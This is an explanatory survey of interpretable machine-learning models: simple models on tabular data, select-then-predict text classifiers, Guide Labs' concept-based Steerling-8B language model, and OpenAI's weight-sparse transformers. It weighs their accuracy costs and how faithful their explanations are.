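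Training a model to be explainable can raise or lower its accuracy, and a model that gains accuracy may still take longer to train. Counterfactual Training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average. Training for consistent explanations raised accuracy at new camera-trap locations but took almost twice as long.

### The case for simple models on tables

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, has long argued that black boxes are often unnecessary. She restated the case in an August interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Her argument starts from the observation that complicated models are no more accurate than simple ones on many high-stakes problems, such as loans, criminal risk and much of healthcare. Rudin considers this obvious even from the standard datasets researchers use to compare methods.

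The explanation Rudin offers is noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records. Suppose a simple model would be right about 90% of applicants and a complex one about 95% if the outcomes followed a fixed rule, but chance reverses 30% of them. Their accuracies become

simple: 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 66%

complex: 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68%

The gap has shrunk from five points to two. With 1,000 test applicants, each figure has a typical sampling error of about 1.5 points, so a test could easily rank the worse model first. The complex model can also fit more of the chance patterns in the training data, which could remove its advantage. Rudin and collaborators have shown in several proofs that, under very general conditions, noise lets simple models do as well as complex ones.

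The next premise is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. Rudin calls the collection of good models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it often contains a simple model. Comparing the models in the set can also show which columns matter in all of them, in only some, or in none, whereas an attribution describes a single model.

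Rudin's last premise is that people can correct a model they understand. Working with the utility Con Edison on New York's power grid, Rudin first tried a black box, which recommended repairs that made no sense. The data included cable records from as far back as the 1880s and tables without documentation. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes. A black box trained on the corrected data might have improved too, so this is better evidence that readable models help people find bad data than that black boxes could not have done better.

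The noise argument is weaker for an organisation with a lot of data. A bank that makes a million decisions a day could easily detect a two-point gap, which would amount to 20,000 decisions a day. The Rashomon effect is also a problem when the data change, because models that are equally good on past applicants can disagree about new ones. A simple model doesn't prevent this, but it lets the bank see whether its decisions depend on age or on years in the job before it has to assess applicants for whom the two differ.

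Rudin's claim about noise concerns many high-stakes problems, not all, and it transfers poorly to photographs and text. A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a column of a loan application. The labels are also often much less noisy, since people usually agree on whether a clear photograph shows a coyote. A simple and accurate model might exist, but nobody has found a short set of rules that identifies a coyote from pixels as accurately as a neural network does, or one that writes a competent paragraph. Developers therefore tend to keep a large network for images and text and make part of it readable.

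### Classifiers that read only selected words

In a select-then-predict classifier, one part reads the whole text and picks out some words, and the other classifies the text from those words alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested two such designs on the same six review datasets they used for attribution methods, again without retraining on the unfamiliar reviews.

In HardKuma, one small recurrent network chooses the words, another classifies the text from those words, and the two train together. In FRESH, an attribution method ranks the words by their importance to an ordinary BERT classifier, and a second BERT trains only on the top-ranked ones. The table compares each design with a network of the same type that reads the full text. The scores are out of 100 and use F1, a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally. The FRESH scores use scaled attention, which was usually the best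 way to rank the words.

| Trained on → tested on | Full-text LSTM (recurrent) | HardKuma | Full-text BERT | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp → Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yelp → SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Pantry → instruments | 55.9 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| Average, 6 familiar tests | 78.0 | 75.4 | 81.7 | 78.8 |
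| Average, 12 unfamiliar tests | 63.0 | 60.8 | 75.3 | 69.9 |

On average, HardKuma scored 2.6 points below the full-text LSTM on familiar reviews and 2.2 points below it on unfamiliar ones, so the gap did not grow with the shift. Chrysostomou and Aletras found no statistically significant difference between the two models in nine of the twelve shifts, but with five runs of each model, such a test can miss a real gap of several points. The gap for FRESH grew from 2.9 points to 5.4, and a good part of the increase came from the Yelp model's poor result on SST.

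The choice of comparison matters even more. HardKuma scored close to a full-text LSTM, its own kind of network, but 14.5 points below a full-text BERT on unfamiliar reviews, and using BERT inside HardKuma did not help. Someone who already uses BERT would therefore lose far more by switching to HardKuma than the LSTM comparison suggests.

The share of words the selectors kept also depended on their training data. HardKuma kept 57% of the words in SST reviews when trained on SST, but only 14% when trained on Yelp, and the Yelp-trained model's F1 was about five points lower. A reader of the shorter explanations might conclude that the reviews contained little relevant text, when the selector had learned from Yelp reviews to keep a small share of the words.

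The classifier can't use a word that the selector removed, so the selection reliably shows which words the classifier received. Chrysostomou and Aletras call these models inherently faithful for this reason. But the selection may not explain the decision, because the selector processes the whole text and can encode its own prediction in its choice of words. For example, it could keep "the" when it classifies a review as positive and "a" when it classifies it as negative. A classifier trained with it would learn this code and answer correctly, although neither word says anything about the film.

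Joint training leaves room for such a code because it rewards only correct answers from the classifier. FRESH trains its classifier afterwards, so the selector cannot adapt to it, but the selection still comes from a network that has processed the whole review and made a prediction. In both designs, the reader learns which words reached the classifier but not why the selector chose them or how the classifier combined them.

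### A language model with built-in concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a much larger attempt by the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts.

Guide Labs first had to name the concepts. It used a language model to attach short tags to 44 million passages, which gave about 500 million tags. It then grouped similar tags and removed duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. Finally, the company trained a smaller network to assign these concepts to passages and used it to label the entire training text, about 11 billion passages.

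Steerling's main network turns the text into an activation h at each position, as in other language models. A concept module then splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for the named concepts, u is the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model finds for itself, and ε is the residual, whatever the concepts leave out. The score for each possible word y is linear in h, so it splits in the same way:

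score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

W_y is the model's list of output weights for that word. If the concept "home loans" would add 3 to the score of "mortgage" at full strength, it adds 2.4 at a strength of 0.8. The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so a person can list every contribution.

The model is also trained to fill in hidden words in blocks of 64 tokens, rather than always predicting the next word as most language models do. A mask symbol therefore appears often during training and comes to stand for missing information.

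### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

The paper uses this design to meet a definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The one it calls agreement requires an attribution to predict what happens when someone changes the model's input or its concepts:

| observed change in score − predicted change | ≤ ξ

where ξ is the error the user will tolerate. The other, validity, requires the model to have been trained on changes of that kind. A method that blanks out words in a model that never saw blanks fails on validity. A probe fails on agreement, because finding information in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it.

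For the concepts, agreement follows from the arithmetic. Removing "home loans" from k lowers the score of "mortgage" by exactly 2.4 if the other parts stay fixed. But the residual is defined as whatever remains, so the three parts add up to h for any set of directions, even random ones. Recalculating the residual after removing the concept would add the 2.4 back and leave the output unchanged. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are the right ones. Whether they are depends on the training, which rewards the model for activating the labelled concepts and randomly switches off part of the residual so that the model can't rely on it.

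When a method simply hides an input word, replacing it with the mask symbol meets the validity condition. Steerling's own input attributions use Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from the mask's vector to the word's vector. Training used only the two ends of this path, so the model never received a vector halfway between the mask and "mortgage", for example, although the paper describes the path as running through states the model was trained on.

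Each concept has its own direction, so adding that direction to the model's activations should steer the model to write about the concept. When Guide Labs tried this after the main training run, about a third of the less frequent concepts never became active, however strongly their directions were added. The paper's explanation is that training had not included such additions, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

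Guide Labs then included short training phases in which it deliberately added concepts. In a trial of this remedy, a judge scored the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its quality.

| Model | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, no steering practice | 1.208 | 0.989 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, with steering practice | 1.244 | 1.139 |

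Practice improved the quality of the steered text, but most of the gain in expressing concepts came from the ordinary extra training, so a lack of practice can't be the only reason the earlier model responded badly. The results still show that a model with named concepts built into its design can end up in internal states it was never trained to handle.

### What the concepts cost

The paper compares Steerling with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, and the others averaged 57.8. After training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6 on a harder set of benchmarks, and five similar models averaged 45.4.

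The models also differ in their data, training and amount of computation, so these gaps don't show how much performance is lost by making a model explainable. Some of Steerling's weak performance came from a mistake in the schedule for hiding words during training. Late in the main run, the schedule hid most of each text, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Further training with a gentler schedule and a better mix of data raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

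Guide Labs made a cleaner comparison with smaller models. It trained two kinds of language model with and without the concept module, using different amounts of computation, and measured how quickly their prediction error fell. Guide Labs concludes that the module causes a small, fixed penalty rather than one that grows with scale.

The data are consistent with that conclusion but can't establish it. Error fell faster with added computation in the models that had concepts, but the paper attributes this partly to a handicap in the small models, where the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters. For ordinary next-word models, the estimated error with unlimited computation was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. This would mean that concepts eventually make a model better, which is hard to believe because the uncertainty is so wide. The largest of these runs also used only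 about 1/250 of Steerling's computation. A matching eight-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data without the module, would be a much better test.

Two experiments on models with about 1.5 billion parameters show the trade-offs more directly. In the first, removing the residual forced the whole prediction through the concepts, which left nothing unexplained but cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from about 36% to 31%. Guide Labs kept the residual. In the second, compressing the table of unnamed concepts did not hurt performance, but the concepts' share of each prediction fell from about 0.90 to 0.80. Guide Labs accepted that loss to save computation, since the compressed table was about 15 times smaller in a model of Steerling's size.

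The concepts themselves require modest computation. The concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters. Labelling the training text took one pass of a 0.6-billion-parameter network over 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate of two per parameter per token. That is 2.4% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train Steerling. The labelling figure excludes the work of building the list of concepts. The main training run used 320 A100 processors for about 21 days.

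Steerling produces the concept contributions along with each prediction, so they need no extra model calls. It may generate text more slowly than an ordinary language model, however. In the benchmarks, both needed one pass per token, but Steerling processed a whole block of 64 tokens on each pass, while an ordinary model processes only the newest token. Steerling can also fill in several tokens per pass, which would recover some of that time but might reduce quality.

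### How much the concepts explain

Concepts accounted for 89% of each prediction in the final model, by a measure that adds up the sizes of the contributions. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so a model could score 89% even if its named concepts contributed very little.

Another measure, concept loss, tests whether the model activates the right named concepts for a passage. Steerling's score, rounded to one digit, is 0.002, where 0 is perfect. This is barely distinguishable from what a model could score without reading the passage. The labelling network assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical passage, so a model that gave every concept the same probability, 0.00025, would have a loss of about 0.0023.

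There is better evidence that the names are meaningful. Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name fitted the words its direction promotes most, and the average was 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a separate study, people saw lists of words typical of a concept and rated possible names without knowing where each came from. They gave the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. That study covered only 34 concepts, and it tested whether the names suited the words in the labelled text, not whether the model used the concepts that way.

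The paper acknowledges that a concept can encode more than its name suggests. A "sports" concept might also encode gender. Its contribution to the score would still be exactly right, but the name would hide part of what that contribution represents. The paper also limits its claim to the final step. The explanation shows that "home loans" raised the score of "mortgage", but the network that activated "home loans" is as opaque as any other.

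The concept measurements use text of the same general kinds as the training data, so they don't show how well the explanations work after a shift. The closest test is the move from documents to conversations. After Steerling learned to follow instructions, the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, although the share of predictions that concepts accounted for also rose slightly. Guide Labs suggests that questions and answers may express different concepts, whereas neighbouring passages in a document tend to share them. Steerling had trained on conversations by then, so text of a completely new kind might make the explanations worse.

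### Networks with few connections

OpenAI simplified the whole network instead of adding a readable layer at the end. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few enough connections for a person to follow.

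They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the string.

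Another circuit determines whether a list is nested inside another by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would misclassify long nested lists as flat, and it did, even with none of its parts frozen. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same error. This is rare evidence of an explanation correctly predicting how a model would fail on unusual inputs. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket network, by contrast, failed where the original succeeded.

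Making weights sparse reduces capability if the total number of weights stays the same. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think it unlikely that they will ever match the best models. Training is inefficient partly because it still calculates a gradient for every weight, including those it sets to zero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a network with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion in total. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online discussion of the method, also calls the training inefficiency terrible and accepts it only because the circuits are so clean.

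Understanding the circuits also takes human labour. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three they studied closely. To help explain existing models, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with small translators that convert between the two sets of activations. They describe those results as preliminary.

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* later reproduced the main results, but also found evidence that the circuits may not match what the full network does. As with removal tests, this could happen because the search selects any small set of parts that gives the right answer when the rest is frozen, while the intact network might compute the answer differently. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit badly damages performance on its task, which shows that the full network needs those parts but not that it uses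 them as the circuit suggests.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks, because one weight can do something different in each of many circuits. It could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks, far more than in ordinary ones. If those explanations hold across all the text a network processes, they would depend less on the choice of task. Gao and colleagues had found that only some parts of their quotation-mark circuit kept the same meaning across the whole training set.

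### Where the distribution problem goes

Training a model on text with some words hidden can prevent the problems that altered inputs cause, but only for the kinds of alteration used in training. Steerling showed this limit when it responded poorly to added concepts.

Building explanations into a model doesn't bring the original input closer to the training data. The bank's loan model is fully explainable, but it still gives a useless score to the applicant who earns 900 thousand.

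A built-in explainer can still be out of distribution. When an amortised explainer fails on a new kind of applicant, the explanation becomes false but the model's prediction is unaffected. A built-in selector or concept is part of the model, so its failure also changes the prediction. Suppose Steerling had a "living rooms" concept that responded only to English, like the feature that Kantamneni and colleagues found in Gemma. On a French text, the explanation would correctly show that the concept contributed zero, and only the concept's name would be misleading.

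New subjects cause a similar problem. Guide Labs fixed the list of named concepts before training, and 38% of them concern science because of the documents it sampled. A subject that appeared later has no named concept of its own, so the model must represent it with the nearest named concepts, the unnamed ones or the residual. The contributions add up exactly whichever of these it uses.

A developer could watch for this with almost no extra computation by recording how much of each prediction comes from the unnamed concepts and the residual. A sudden rise in that share would suggest that the named concepts no longer fit the data. The check would miss a named concept that had started to respond to the wrong thing, since its share of the prediction could stay the same. To find that kind of error, someone would have to read some of the new text and compare it with the concepts the model outputs.
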